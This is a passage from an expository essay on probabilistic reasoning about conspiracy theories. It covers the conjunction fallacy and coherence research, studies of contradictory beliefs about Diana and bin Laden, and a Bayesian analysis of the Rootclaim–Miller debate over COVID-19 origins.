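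Mayo, in *Duhem's Problem, the Bayesian Way, and Error Statistics*, objects more broadly that the Bayesian approach does not settle which hypothesis to reject when an experiment goes wrong, although scientists often do. In the table, for example, the verdict on the photograph depends on each person's starting probabilities. Poth and Dolega answer that these should reflect the past record of the theory and of the auxiliary hypothesis. This is sensible advice, but it doesn't follow from Bayes' rule, and a person who starts at 90% for no good reason can still satisfy the rule. Poth and Dolega also admit that many rescues now considered glorious may have looked desperate at the time.

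Their defence of such believers is strongest over short periods. After enough failed predictions, the theory's probability should fall unless one assumption, such as a single cover-up that defeats every inquiry, can explain all the failures. They therefore consider theories that keep needing new assumptions, such as QAnon and the flat Earth, irrational.

Gershman describes an experiment he ran with Dorfman and others that bears on whether real people protect their beliefs in this way. Participants looked for gold in two mines, each with a fixed chance of yielding gold or rocks. In one condition, they knew that a bandit sometimes secretly replaced the contents with rocks. In another, a tycoon sometimes replaced them with gold. People learned less from finding rocks when they knew about the bandit, which is the right response to evidence that someone may have planted.

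People also resist evidence for other reasons. *Deconstructing the Conspiratorial Mind* (Rigoli, 2022) presents a model in which a person may accept a theory because wrongly rejecting it would have serious consequences. A young woman who badly wants children might accept that COVID-19 vaccines secretly reduce fertility, even if the evidence favours the opposite, because wrongly rejecting the theory could reduce her chance of having them. She would sincerely think she was following the evidence. To an observer, this could look the same as Strevens's kind of protection. Gershman suggests that researchers could tell the two apart by measuring people's prior probabilities and likelihoods separately and checking whether their final beliefs match Bayes' rule, but by 2018 nobody had done this systematically for auxiliary hypotheses.

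### A conspiracy that changes nothing anyone could see

In 1994, a German student named Achim Held posted a joke online claiming that the city of Bielefeld does not exist. Held asked readers whether they knew anyone from Bielefeld, had ever been there, or knew anyone who had. According to the joke, anybody who answered yes was either part of the conspiracy or one of its victims. In 2019, the city's marketing office offered a million euros to anyone who could prove that Bielefeld doesn't exist, and nobody won the money.

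If the conspirators can fake a railway station, a university and the memories of visitors, the theory that the city is fake predicts exactly what we would observe if the city were real. The two theories are empirically equivalent, meaning no observation could favour one over the other. Every likelihood ratio is 1, so the posterior odds always equal the prior odds. If two people's prior odds on the fake city differ by a factor of 1,000, their odds will still differ by that factor after a lifetime of visits.

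Scorzato (2025), in *A not-too-simple solution to Goodman's New Riddle of induction*, argues that scientists constantly face infinitely many theories that fit their data, since one can always suppose that an instrument malfunctioned on some particular day. Evidence and probability alone therefore can't explain why scientists reject most of these theories. Scientists must also value something else, such as simple assumptions.

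Simplicity is hard to measure, however, because it depends on the language we use. A physicist could invent one symbol that stands for all the laws of nature and write physics as the statement that this symbol equals zero. Similarly, "They control everything" is a short sentence that stands for thousands of separate deceptions. Scorzato proposes counting a theory's assumptions only in a form that includes quantities people can measure directly. For the fake city, that would mean specifying who built the station, who pays the students and how visitors come to remember streets that aren't there.

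The prior should also be low because the conspirators did not have to imitate an ordinary city. Suppose someone gives a 1% probability to a group powerful enough to fake Bielefeld. That group could have shown us different streets, a ruin, an empty field or nothing at all. If it had 1,000 equally likely choices and only one matches what we see, the version of the theory that fits our observations perfectly starts at 0.001%. A fair comparison also has to count the many ways the real city could have turned out. A believer might reply that the conspirators would copy whatever the real city would have looked like, but that is a further assumption about their aims and needs its own probability.

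René Descartes imagined a more extreme theory of this kind, in which an evil demon devotes all its power to deceiving one person about everything, including the existence of the sky and the person's own hands. *Partners in crime* (Schönbaumsfeld, 2024) compares this with global conspiracy theories, in which the plotters control virtually every source of information. One of Schönbaumsfeld's former students began to take global conspiracies seriously after learning about Descartes's demon in class. The student believed that Bill Gates was using the pandemic to take over the world. When Schönbaumsfeld objected that the media and scientific journals could hardly all be involved, the student answered that Gates funded and controlled them.

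Basham argues that global conspiracies deserve a serious prior probability because we know of so many real conspiracies. Schönbaumsfeld replies that we know of them through newspapers, courts and parliaments. If a global conspiracy controlled those sources, we would have no reason to believe that Watergate happened, or to raise the prior because of it.

Schönbaumsfeld then claims that evidence of real conspiracies rules out a global one. This seems too strong, since plotters with total control could have invented Watergate as well. The reply removes Basham's reason for a high prior, but it doesn't reduce the prior to zero. Schönbaumsfeld also argues that being able to imagine a deception is no evidence for it. For example, owls outside a window could be stuffed birds planted by Bill Gates, but that possibility gives nobody a reason to check.

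## What internal consistency does and does not show

A story is internally consistent if its parts do not contradict one another. An inconsistent story can't be true as a whole, so a contradiction is a good reason to reject a conspiracy theory or at least to give up one part of it. But consistency is no evidence that a conspiracy theory is true, because most rival stories are consistent too, and at most one of them can be true.

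Consistency still persuades people. A detailed story often sounds truer than a vague one, though the added detail makes it less probable. Two sources that tell the same story sound more reliable than one, but whether they are depends on how they came to agree.

### Why a longer story is less probable

Two claims together can't be more probable than either one alone. The probability of both is

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B|A),

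where P(B|A) is the probability of B if A is true. Since P(B|A) is at most 1, multiplying by it can never raise P(A).

Suppose a theory about the official's death has five parts: a rival ordered the killing, a guard let the killer in, an accomplice switched off the camera, the killer pushed the official, and a pathologist hid the signs of a struggle. If the parts are independent and each has a probability of 80%, the probability that all five are true is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. A listener who finds every part likely may not notice that the whole theory is probably false.

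The parts of a real plot usually make one another more likely. If a story has five parts, the first is 80% likely, and each later part is 95% likely given the parts before it, the whole story is about 65% likely. However strongly the parts support one another, the story can't be more likely than its first part, and adding a sixth part can't make it more likely.

Only this version of the theory loses probability. The claim that somebody plotted to kill the official also covers plots with an honest pathologist, so it can be much more probable than the five-part story. The same rule applies to official accounts. "The official slipped" is more probable than "the official slipped on a loose carpet while hurrying to a meeting".

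A detail can make a conspiracy theory more probable if an investigator found it, but not if a storyteller added it. Suppose the probability of a plot is 10%, and 30% of such plots would involve bribing the pathologist. The probability that there was a plot and the pathologist was bribed is then 3%. But if the police find a suspicious payment to the pathologist, the probability of a plot rises from 10% to 77%, assuming such a payment would turn up 30% of the time after a plot and 1% of the time otherwise.

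### Why detail persuades

In 1983 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman gave people a description of Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate who cared deeply about discrimination. Many participants thought she was more likely to be a bank teller and an active feminist than to be a bank teller. This mistake is called the conjunction fallacy. *Belief in Conspiracy Theories and Susceptibility to the Conjunction Fallacy* (Brotherton and French, 2014) reports that between 50% and 90% of participants typically made it across versions of the problem.

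Tversky and Kahneman thought people were judging by resemblance. Linda sounds like a feminist, so the longer statement seems to fit her better, even though it is true of fewer women. The effect seems strongest when the combination suggests a motive or a cause, and conspiracy theories often supply one. For example, some theorists believe that a man who opened an umbrella moments before the shots that killed Kennedy was signaling to the gunmen.

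Connecting facts in this way can be good reasoning. Wojtowicz and DeDeo (2020), in *From Probability to Consilience*, separate the support that an explanation gets from each fact on its own from the support it gets by linking the facts, which they call co-explanation. Co-explanation is the logarithm of

P(x₁, x₂|E) / [P(x₁|E) × P(x₂|E)],

where E is the explanation and x₁ and x₂ are two facts. In the official's case, a missing diary was 50% likely under a plot, but 80% likely if the plotters had also switched off the camera. This link makes the two facts together 1.6 times as likely under a plot.

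But the link may need an extra assumption, such as an accomplice in the official's household. If the chance of such an accomplice is one in ten, the theory loses a factor of ten to gain a factor of 1.6. Wojtowicz and DeDeo suggest that conspiracy theorists may overrate co-explanation and underrate simplicity, and so notice the gain but overlook the loss.

This is a conjecture, and people don't always prefer the explanation that connects more. In an experiment that Wojtowicz and DeDeo describe, participants had to explain why a woman called Lois painted her nails in the shower. They tended to prefer the explanation that she was afraid of spilling polish on an antique rug to the explanation that she was obsessive-compulsive, even though the second would also explain many other things she might do.

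### Do believers make this mistake more often?

Brotherton and French tested whether people who believe conspiracy theories are especially prone to the conjunction fallacy. They gave 91 members of the public in London 24 short scenarios, eight about everyday matters, eight with a paranormal theme and eight with a conspiratorial one. In one scenario, Patrick tests drugs for a pharmaceutical company and discovers that a common drug is linked to an increased risk of heart disease. Participants rated the chances out of 100 that a computer failure destroyed Patrick's data, that the company took him off the project, and that both things happened. They made an error if they rated the combination as more likely than at least one of the single events.

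Participants also rated well-known conspiracy theories about events such as Kennedy's death and the moon landings. The average participant made 8.2 errors, and 93% made at least one. People who gave the theories higher ratings tended to make more errors, with a correlation of 0.37 (0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one). The half of the sample with the higher ratings averaged 9.7 errors, and the other half averaged 6.6. The correlation was 0.36 for both the everyday and the conspiratorial scenarios, which suggests a general habit of reasoning rather than one specific to conspiracies.

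Brotherton and French then repeated the test with 95 first-year psychology students, using a questionnaire about conspiracies in general that didn't name particular events. The students judged the 16 everyday and conspiratorial scenarios. The correlation was 0.29. The more conspiratorial half averaged 8.6 errors, and the other half averaged 6.8.

These differences are modest. A correlation of 0.37 accounts for about 14% of the variation in errors, and people who doubted the theories made many errors too. The "believers" in the London study gave an average rating of 3.6 on a scale from 1 to 7, below the neutral point, so many of them were merely less sceptical than the others.

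Dagnall, Denovan and colleagues ran a similar study with 246 people, mostly students, in *Statistical Bias and Endorsement of Conspiracy Theories*. Participants chose the most likely outcome from a list instead of rating each one. People with stronger conspiracy beliefs again tended to make more errors, whatever the topic, but the correlations were weaker, between about 0.15 and 0.26. Skill at judging random sequences, such as coin tosses, was not significantly related to conspiracy belief.

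Researchers at the University of Graz found a narrower effect. People who believed conspiracy theories about the coronavirus made more errors in scenarios about the coronavirus, but not in the control scenarios. Religious people likewise made more errors only in scenarios about miraculous healing. This suggests that people overrate the probability of a combination of events mainly when it fits something they already believe.

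All three groups found that believers were more prone to errors about conspiracies, but they disagree about whether this extends to other topics. Their correlations can't show whether making these errors leads to the belief. Because the fallacy is so common, it is better at explaining why a detailed plot can persuade almost anyone than why some people believe in plots and others don't.

### When agreement between sources counts

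Suppose exactly one of ten suspects killed the official, and each has a prior probability of 10%. A witness names the killer half the time and otherwise names one of the other nine at random. If the witness names the official's deputy, the likelihood ratio is 9, because the witness would do so with probability 1/2 if the deputy is guilty and 1/18 if not. The odds that the deputy is guilty rise from 1:9 to 1:1, a probability of 50%.

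If a second witness independently names the deputy too, another factor of 9 raises the odds to 9 to 1, a probability of 90%. Neither witness is reliable, but two mistaken witnesses would seldom pick the same innocent person. If the second witness only repeated the first, they would name the deputy whoever was guilty, and the probability would stay at 50%. If both witnesses were guessing, they would be as likely to name an innocent deputy as a guilty one, and the probability would stay at 10%.

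| How the two statements arose | Probability that the deputy did it |
|---|---|
| The witnesses are independent | 90% |
| The second witness had a 10% chance of copying the first | 79% |
| The second witness had a 50% chance of copying the first | 59% |
| The second witness certainly copied the first | 50% |
| Both witnesses guessed | 10% |

The statements agree perfectly in every row, so we can't use their agreement to work out which row we are in. Even a small chance of copying removes much of the benefit, as we would expect from the rule for dependent evidence. If a hundred websites took their story about a plot from the same documentary, the last ninety-nine may add little evidence to the first.

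Witnesses can also mislead without copying each other. Suppose a newspaper has printed the deputy's photograph, and every witness who would otherwise name a random innocent person names the deputy instead. Two independent witnesses would then both name the deputy every time if the deputy were guilty, and a quarter of the time if the deputy were innocent. The likelihood ratio is only 4, so the probability of guilt is 31% rather than 90%. For the same reason, agreement among people who would blame the CIA for anything is weak evidence against the CIA.

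Agreement is stronger evidence when the witnesses had more ways to be wrong. With 100 suspects instead of ten, one witness still raises the probability to only 50%, but a second, independent witness who names the same suspect raises it to 99%. This is why detectives value agreement about an odd detail they haven't made public. The philosopher C. I. Lewis argued in 1946 that several independent witnesses who tell the same story can make it highly probable, even if nobody would trust any of them alone.

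Lewis's argument raises the question of whether a set of claims is more likely to be true when the claims fit together better. Philosophers call this fit coherence, which is different from the probabilistic coherence of one person's degrees of belief. In the early 2000s, Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann, and separately Erik Olsson, proved that the more coherent of two sets of claims isn't always the more probable, however coherence is measured. This holds even if the witnesses reporting the claims are independent and equally reliable and the two sets were equally probable before the witnesses reported them.

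A simple case shows why. Suppose each of three independent witnesses reports one part of a three-part story. Let x be the probability that a witness reports a claim if it is false, divided by the probability that the witness reports it if it is true. A reliable witness has a low x. Let a₀ be the prior probability that all three claims are true, and let a₁, a₂ and a₃ be the prior probabilities that exactly one, two or three of them are false. Each false claim makes the three reports less likely by a factor of x, so the probability of the whole story after the reports is

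a₀ / (a₀ + a₁x + a₂x² + a₃x³).

The table compares two stories with the same prior probability of 10%.

| | All true | One false | Two false | All false | After poor witnesses (x = 0.5) | After good witnesses (x = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Story 1 | 10% | 20% | 0% | 70% | 35% | 83% |
| Story 2 | 10% | 0% | 90% | 0% | 31% | 92% |

Story 1 is more probable if the witnesses are less reliable, and Story 2 if they are more reliable. How well the parts of a story fit together doesn't depend on who reports them, so ranking the two stories by fit alone must give the wrong order in at least one case. If x is 1, the witnesses are equally likely to report a falsehood or a truth, and the probability of each story stays at 10% however well its parts fit.

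### Diana murdered and Diana alive

A person may also believe two stories that are each consistent but contradict one another. Many writers have accused conspiracy theorists of doing this. In *Dead and Alive* (2012), Wood, Douglas and Sutton asked 137 British psychology students to rate, from 1 to 7, how strongly they agreed with several theories about Princess Diana, who died in a car crash in Paris in 1997. Students who agreed more strongly that Diana had faked her own death also tended to agree more strongly that business enemies of her companion Dodi Fayed's family had killed her (the correlation was 0.25).

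In a second study, 102 students rated two theories about Osama bin Laden, whom American forces killed in a 2011 raid in Pakistan: that he was already dead before the raid, and that he was still alive. These ratings also rose together, but the relationship disappeared once Wood and colleagues controlled for the belief that the American government was hiding something. They concluded that people who distrust the authorities will give some credit to any theory that opposes the official account, even if it contradicts another theory they find credible.

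Ratings of two theories can be positively correlated even if nobody believes either one. Suppose 60 out of 100 people rate both theories 1, and the other 40 rate the first 2 and the second 3. The correlation is perfect, yet everybody disagrees with both. The average rating for the faked death in Wood and colleagues' study was only 1.52.

*More False Claims from Lewandowsky* (2013), a polemical post on the blog Climate Audit, reported that only two students in the raw data had agreed, both weakly, that Diana faked her death, and that neither agreed she was murdered. The post criticized the psychologist Stephan Lewandowsky, who had written that conspiracy theorists often believe both. Wood replied that other statistical tests gave similar correlations and that so few students accepted the faked death that few could be expected to accept both theories. Wood's reply defends the correlation but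 not the claim that people believed contradictory things.

Hagen (2018) also argues in *Conspiracy Theorists and Monological Belief Systems* that a rating of 2 is relatively high when the average is 1.52, but does not amount to belief. Scores in the bin Laden study combined agreement with ratings of how plausible, convincing, worth considering and coherent each theory was. Someone who distrusts the government may reasonably find two rival theories more worth considering than a trusting person does. Hagen also points out that some of the Diana theories were compatible, since British agents and the Fayeds' enemies could have worked together.

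Hagen borrows an example from Lee Basham. If you have lost your keys, you may think it quite probable that you left them in the front door and equally probable that you left them in the kitchen, without believing that they are in both places. This works as long as the two probabilities add up to no more than 1, so you could reasonably give each place 50% but not 90%.

### Counting the people who believe both

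*Just Dead, Not Alive* (van Prooijen, Wahring and colleagues, 2023) reports four studies that separated people who accepted the official account of an event from people who rejected it. The researchers asked 7,641 adults in Britain, the Netherlands and the United States about events such as the deaths of Diana, Hitler and the financier Jeffrey Epstein. For each event, participants said whether the official account was true and rated two contradictory conspiracy theories from 1 to 5.

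Across all participants, ratings of the two theories had a correlation of 0.40. The correlation was 0.43 among those who accepted the official account and −0.13 among those who rejected it. It was −0.25 when one theory implied that a person was dead and the other that the person was alive. In the first British study, for example, people who rejected the official account of Epstein's suicide gave an average rating of 4.09 to the theory that he was murdered and 1.78 to the theory that he bought his way out of prison. The original correlation therefore came mostly from people who believed neither theory.

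The pattern was less clear when both theories left the person dead or no death was involved. Dutch participants who rejected the official view of climate change tended to give higher ratings both to the theory that climate change has natural causes and to the theory that it doesn't exist. The correlation was 0.33. Van Prooijen and colleagues also found that a few people accepted both theories in a pair. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Conspiracy Theorists May Not Always Think Rationally*, van Prooijen calls them "the exceptions, not the rule." In *Still very much dead and alive*, Miani, Cruz and Lewandowsky (2026) report that they averaged under 3% of participants, but dispute that this settles the matter.

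Miani and colleagues agree that Wood's correlations can't show that anyone holds contradictory beliefs, but they argue that a correlation can't show that no one does either. If one person gives two mutually exclusive theories probabilities of 0.9 and 0.6, and another gives them 0.6 and 0.9, the correlation is negative, yet each person's probabilities add up to 1.5, when they can't consistently exceed 1.

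They therefore measure each person separately. They convert ratings into probabilities, so that "strongly disagree" becomes 0 and "strongly agree" becomes 1, with the other answers evenly spaced between them. If A and B are a person's probabilities for two exclusive theories, probabilistic coherence requires A + B ≤ 1. On a graph with A on one axis and B on the other, the line A + B = 1 marks the limit. The incoherence score is the distance by which a person's answers lie beyond it:

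I = (A + B − 1) / √2 if A + B is more than 1, and 0 otherwise.

Someone who assigns a probability of 0.9 to the theory that Diana faked her death and 0.4 to the theory that MI6 killed her gets a score of 0.3/√2, or about 0.21. The highest possible score is about 0.71, for a person who is certain of both theories.

Miani and colleagues applied this score to eight earlier studies with 8,590 participants, including those by van Prooijen's group. They measured general conspiracy belief with a questionnaire or, where there was none, by how many official accounts a person rejected. About 79% of participants were coherent on every pair of theories. In their statistical model, the probability of being incoherent on at least one pair was 3% for the weakest believers in conspiracies and 91% for the strongest. Participants were also incoherent more often than expected if their answers to the two theories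 in a pair were unrelated.

The figures of 3% and 91% measure different things, as the table shows.

| Figure | People | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Under 3% | All participants in van Prooijen and colleagues' studies, on average | Endorsed both theories |
| 21% | All participants in the eight studies | Went over the limit on at least one pair |
| 28% | People who rejected the official account of an event, on average | Went over the limit for that event |
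| 58% | People above the midpoint in general conspiracy belief | Went over the limit on at least one pair |
| 91% | The strongest believers, as the model predicts | Went over the limit on at least one pair |

Three differences widen the gap between the figures. The low figure includes everyone, most of whom accept the official accounts, while the 91% applies only to people at the top of the scale. The 91% is also a point on a fitted curve, whereas the researchers counted the 58% directly. Finally, people who answer questions about several events have several chances to exceed the limit. Someone with an independent 28% chance of exceeding it on each of eight events would do so at least once 93% of the time.

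A person can also exceed the limit of 1 without believing both theories. On a five-point scale, "disagree" becomes 0.25, "unsure" 0.5, "agree" 0.75 and "strongly agree" 1. Someone who is unsure whether MI6 killed Diana and agrees that she faked her death therefore has a total of 1.25. So does someone who strongly agrees with one theory and disagrees with the other, even though this person has clearly chosen one. The conversion treats "strongly agree" as complete certainty, which few people would intend, so some of the incoherence in the eight studies probably comes from the scale.

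### Asking for probabilities directly

Miani and colleagues addressed this concern with an experiment in which 469 American adults gave probabilities from 0 to 100. Participants read 16 invented stories set in Europe, so they couldn't just repeat theories they had already heard. In one story, Chloe, the eight-year-old daughter of a member of the European Parliament, disappears from a ski school. Her father asks the European Union to pay for a search, and she comes home after three days.

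Each participant judged one pair of statements per story. Some pairs described two conspiracies, for example that Chloe's father had secretly held her to misuse public money, and that she had escaped from people who were secretly forcing her to work. Others described two accidents, a fall from a cliff and an avalanche. The rest paired a claim about a conspiracy or an accident with its denial. The probabilities of a claim and its denial must add up to exactly 100, while those of two rival explanations may add up to less.

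When people assigned probabilities to two conspiracies, those who scored higher on general conspiracy belief went over the limit more often, and by more. With a claim and its denial, their totals differed from 100 more often but not by a larger amount, whether the claim was about a conspiracy or an accident. Counting totals from 95 to 105 as coherent made almost no difference. With two accidents, conspiracy belief had no significant relationship with incoherence.

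Miani and colleagues infer that people with strong conspiracy beliefs are somewhat less careful to check that their probabilities add up, and that they also give a higher probability to any explanation that fits their distrust of the authorities. Their account resembles Wood and colleagues' original one, and it might help explain why studies of the conjunction fallacy have had conflicting results on whether believers make more errors on every topic.

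The experiment avoids the problem with the rating scale, but some of its paired explanations could both be true, in which case a total above 100 isn't a mistake. For example, an avalanche could sweep a child off a cliff, and a father who hid his daughter could have put her in a place where people forced her to work. Many participants also exceeded 100 only slightly. The experiment is therefore good evidence that conspiracy believers assign too much probability to rival plots, but not that most of them firmly believe two contradictory things.

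If someone assigns two incompatible theories about Diana probabilities that add up to more than 1, their degrees of belief are incoherent, but that is not evidence against either theory. Dividing each probability by the total makes them coherent, but it doesn't make them accurate.

Pointing out a contradiction may not change a believer's mind. Miani and colleagues describe experiments by Marija Petrović and Iris Žeželj, who trained people to spot inconsistencies, asked them to reconcile incompatible claims, or confronted them with their own inconsistent beliefs. None of these methods reduced agreement with incompatible claims, largely because participants explained the conflict away.

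## The COVID-19 origins debate

Several people have publicly calculated probabilities for how the COVID-19 pandemic began, working largely from the same evidence. The pandemic started in Wuhan, a Chinese city with a large seafood market and a laboratory that studies bat coronaviruses, the Wuhan Institute of Virology. Most virologists think the virus passed to people from an animal, probably at the market. The rival theory is that it escaped from the laboratory.

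A lab leak would most likely have been an accident, so the theory is a conspiracy theory only because it requires somebody to have hidden the leak. There was certainly some concealment. The Chinese government restricted research on the origins within months, and international investigators couldn't visit the market for more than a year. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, also counts a cover-up by Western virologists, who privately gave a leak about even odds early on but tried to steer the public away from the idea. But a government afraid of blame would hide evidence of infected market animals as readily as evidence of a leak, so China's secrecy hardly favours either origin.

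### A bet of $100,000 a side

Rootclaim had concluded that the virus leaked from a lab, and Saar Wilf offered to bet on this, as he did on its other conclusions. Peter Miller, a little-known programmer and physics student, accepted in the comments on Alexander's blog. Miller had once been neutral or slightly favourable towards the leak theory but was now over 90% sure it was false. The $100,000 stake was a large part of everything he owned, whereas Wilf had sold a company for $169 million.

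Miller thought a fair judge would side with him about 80% of the time. If the two judges' errors were unrelated, the chance that both would vote against him would be 0.2 × 0.2, or 4%. But the judges would watch the same debate, and a bad performance might lose him both votes. If they were certain to agree, the risk would be 20%.

The judges were Will van Treuren, a pharmaceutical entrepreneur with a background in bacteriology and immunology, and Eric Stansifer, an applied mathematician with experience in mathematical virology. Each received $5,000 for about 100 hours of work. Alexander held the stakes for a fee of $1,000.

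The debate had three sessions and lasted about 15 hours. The first session covered the earliest cases. The second covered the virus's genes, and the biotech entrepreneur Yuri Deigin spoke in Wilf's place. The third covered how to combine the evidence into a probability. Both judges decided in favor of Miller, who argued for an animal origin.

### The three facts that carry most of the weight

The first five confirmed cases came from the Huanan Seafood Market, as did about half of the next 40. Some of its stalls sold live wild animals, including raccoon dogs, which can catch the virus. Miller argued that a leaked virus could have surfaced anywhere in Wuhan, and that only about 1 in 10,000 of the city's residents worked as vendors at the market.

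Wilf answered that an infected person could have carried the virus into a crowded, badly ventilated building full of cold, wet surfaces where it survives well. The cases without any link to the market would then have come from earlier spread. Miller replied that infections doubled about every 3.5 days, both in the market and elsewhere. If the virus had started spreading four weeks earlier, there would have been eight more doublings and 256 times as many cases. Wilf thought it might have spread more slowly before anyone noticed it.

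The location of the laboratory favours a leak. Wilf divided Wuhan's population by the urban population of East Asia and estimated a 1.5% chance that a natural pandemic would start there. Miller used southern China instead and got 3%, though he thought Wuhan's role in the wildlife trade might raise this to 10%. If a leak were certain to start in Wuhan, the likelihood ratio in its favour would be 67 on Wilf's figure and 10 on Miller's highest. Miller pointed out that other Chinese cities also have high-security laboratories, but they did far less work on coronaviruses. Alexander thought Miller clearly lost this point.

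The COVID-19 virus's spike protein has a furin cleavage site, a short stretch that a human enzyme cuts, which helps the virus infect the airways. No other known virus in its subgroup has one. Twelve extra genetic letters in a row create the site. In 2018, the Wuhan laboratory joined American scientists in a grant proposal that included adding such sites to bat viruses.

Miller pointed out that the proposal failed and had assigned this work to the University of North Carolina. The site is also an odd version that no engineer had used before, and virologists would have expected it to work badly. Natural insertions of similar length occur in other viruses, and the laboratory's published lists contained no virus close enough to serve as a starting point. Deigin replied that laboratories often have unpublished samples and that researchers might have deliberately chosen an odd site to study how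 such features arise in nature.

### Six answers

Wilf, Miller, the two judges, and two viewers, Alexander and Daniel Filan, each produced a set of numbers. A reader's comment on Astral Codex Ten lists the six results as powers of ten, and the table converts them into odds.

| Analyst | Part in the debate | Odds on a leak | Probability of a leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wilf | Argued for a leak | 500 to 1 in favour | 99.8% |
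| Alexander | Viewer | 16 to 1 against | 6% |
| Filan | Viewer | 25 to 1 against | 4% |
| van Treuren | Judge | 320 to 1 against | 0.3% |
| Stansifer | Judge | 1,300 to 1 against | 0.08% |
| Miller | Argued for an animal origin | 5 × 10²⁰ to 1 against | practically zero |

The highest and lowest estimates differ by 23 orders of magnitude (factors of ten). Alexander puts the range at about 7 orders of magnitude without Miller, and at a factor of 50 among the four people who had not taken a side. In the reader's list, the corresponding figures are just under 6 orders of magnitude and a factor of about 80.

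Miller produced his figure to mock one of Wilf's. During the debate, Wilf had mentioned odds of 700 million to 1 in favour of a leak, to show what the evidence would imply if nobody allowed for human error. Miller responded by multiplying twenty unlikely stages together. Wilf later asked Alexander to use Rootclaim's corrected figures in the comparison, but Miller had never prepared corrected figures and didn't ask for a change. The table therefore compares Rootclaim's cautious estimate with a number Miller meant as a joke, and Alexander apologised to Miller for this.

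The four neutral estimates look closer than they are because they are all near zero. If two people's odds differed by a factor of 50 and were equally far from even odds in opposite directions, one would put the probability of a leak at 88% and the other at 12%.

### Why the estimates differ

Wilf's estimate differs from the others mostly because of the market evidence. Miller's likelihood ratio of 10,000 assumes that an animal outbreak was certain to start at the market. Wilf objected that this probability also has to be estimated. Wilf gave an animal outbreak in Wuhan less than a 3% chance of first appearing there, because most animal-to-human infections in the 2003 SARS epidemic happened at restaurants and among other food handlers. Wilf gave a leaked virus at least a 1% chance. These estimates produce a ratio below 3, which Wilf reduced further because nobody had found an infected animal.

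Alexander accepted part of this. He divided the 10,000 by four, assuming that the market accounted for a quarter of the opportunities for infection from animals in Wuhan, and then by five, partly because Wilf was so confident. That left 500. His final odds were 16 to 1 against a leak, so all his other evidence together must have favoured a leak by about 31 to 1. Wilf (2024), in *COVID origins debate*, made the same point and calculated that Alexander's figures would put the probability of a leak at 94% if the market evidence were given no weight.

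On Alexander's other figures, then, an animal origin is more likely only if the market's ratio is above about 31. The ratio depends on how likely it is that seafood markets attract early clusters of this virus for some reason unrelated to live animals. Suppose a leaked virus had a 1-in-10 chance of surfacing at the Huanan market if they do, and Miller's 1-in-10,000 chance if they don't. With Alexander's 25% chance for an animal outbreak, the results are as follows.

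| Chance that markets attract early clusters | Market's likelihood ratio | Probability of an animal origin |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 227 | 88% |
| 5% | 49 | 61% |
| 20% | 12 | 29% |

Raising the estimate on this one question from 5% to 20% is enough to make a person change sides. Wilf argued for a high figure because several outbreaks began at seafood markets, including the Xinfadi market in Beijing, when China had almost no COVID-19. Wild animals had not started these outbreaks, since the virus descended from the Wuhan strain. Miller replied that contaminated goods had caused them. At Xinfadi, investigators traced the outbreak to a salmon stall and found the virus on five sealed fish from its supplier. Wilf asked why so many of these outbreaks began at markets when frozen goods go to many other places. Alexander answered that there had also been outbreaks in seafood warehouses and on docks,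 and that markets have many more visitors.

Wilf and Alexander also disagreed about whether anyone had predicted an outbreak at a market. Wilf called the suspicion of markets hindsight. Alexander found several warnings about Chinese wet markets from 2004 to 2007, one of which also named laboratories as a possible source of the next epidemic. Neither the suspicion of markets nor the suspicion of laboratories was therefore only hindsight.

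The furin site illustrates Wilf's complaint that only Rootclaim allowed for error. Wilf could have claimed that such a site had a one-in-a-million chance of arising naturally, but to leave room for mistakes he used a ratio of only 20 or 30 in favour of a leak (Astral Codex Ten gives both figures). The judges mostly adopted this low figure. Combining a ratio of a million for the site with Miller's ratio of 10,000 for the market, which favours an animal origin, gives odds of 100 to 1 for a leak. Reducing the site's ratio to 20 gives odds of 500 to 1 for an animal origin. If both sides allow for error, using 20 for the site and 50 for the market, the odds for an animal origin are only 2.5 to 1.

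Wilf's complaint is fair as arithmetic, but it doesn't show that the leak theory should have won. The one-in-a-million figure is as questionable as the one-in-10,000 figure, and it doesn't account for how unlikely an engineer was to choose that odd site. Alexander also couldn't think of a good reason why Miller's market figure might be wrong, so he had no way to decide whether to reduce it to 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 10.

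Miller and Alexander even argued about how to structure the calculation. They disputed whether it counts the same fact twice to start with a prior for laboratory leaks, add a factor for Wuhan, and then add another for an escape from that particular laboratory.

### What the participants concluded

Wilf says that the judges misused the method because he hadn't explained it well enough, and that he hadn't expected them to do the arithmetic. He says they couldn't decide between the two sides' figures and settled on "some average of the two", which favoured the side with the more extreme numbers.

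The judges describe their decisions differently. Stansifer wrote about 30,000 words on the evidence before attempting a calculation. He included it only because that seemed fair after he had criticised Rootclaim's, and he doubted that Bayes' rule was a suitable way to estimate the answer. Van Treuren worked separately by intuition and by calculation, and was relieved when the results matched. He thought that such calculations "maximize legibility, not objectivity", because choosing the evidence and numbers still requires intuition. If the arithmetic was an afterthought, correcting it would not have reversed the verdicts.

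Alexander's own calculations did not settle the question either. His first, which contained errors, put the probability of an animal origin at 99.999%, but he planned to ignore it and keep his estimate of about 90%. The corrected version gave 95%, which he called a coincidence.

Alexander concluded that the procedure doesn't work on questions like this one, because there is too much evidence and nobody knows how to quantify it. He allowed that ordinary reasoning may be no better, since the odds given by someone 99% sure of a leak and someone 99% sure of an animal origin already differ by a factor of about 10,000. He suggested that Wilf train five people in the method and test whether they reach the same answers without comparing notes. Wilf doubted that this would persuade many people but had no better idea. Wilf offered Miller a second debate, which Miller declined. He said he would prefer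 written arguments to video, because Miller's memory and quick replies had been hard to match. By the end of the debate, Rootclaim had published an updated analysis that gave a leak an even higher probability.

Opinion among viewers moved the other way. On the prediction site Manifold, the odds on who would win the debate started at 70 to 30 for Wilf and swung to Miller as the videos appeared, though hints from the participants may have caused some of the later movement. Another Manifold market, on whether the virus had leaked from a lab, fell only from about 70% to 60%. Alexander went from even odds to 90 to 10 for an animal origin. Around the same time, the Good Judgment Project's superforecasters, who have excellent records at predicting events, settled on 75 to 25 for an animal origin. The 168 scientists from 47 countries surveyed by the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute also favoured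 an animal origin overall, although Alexander links to criticism of how the survey was run.

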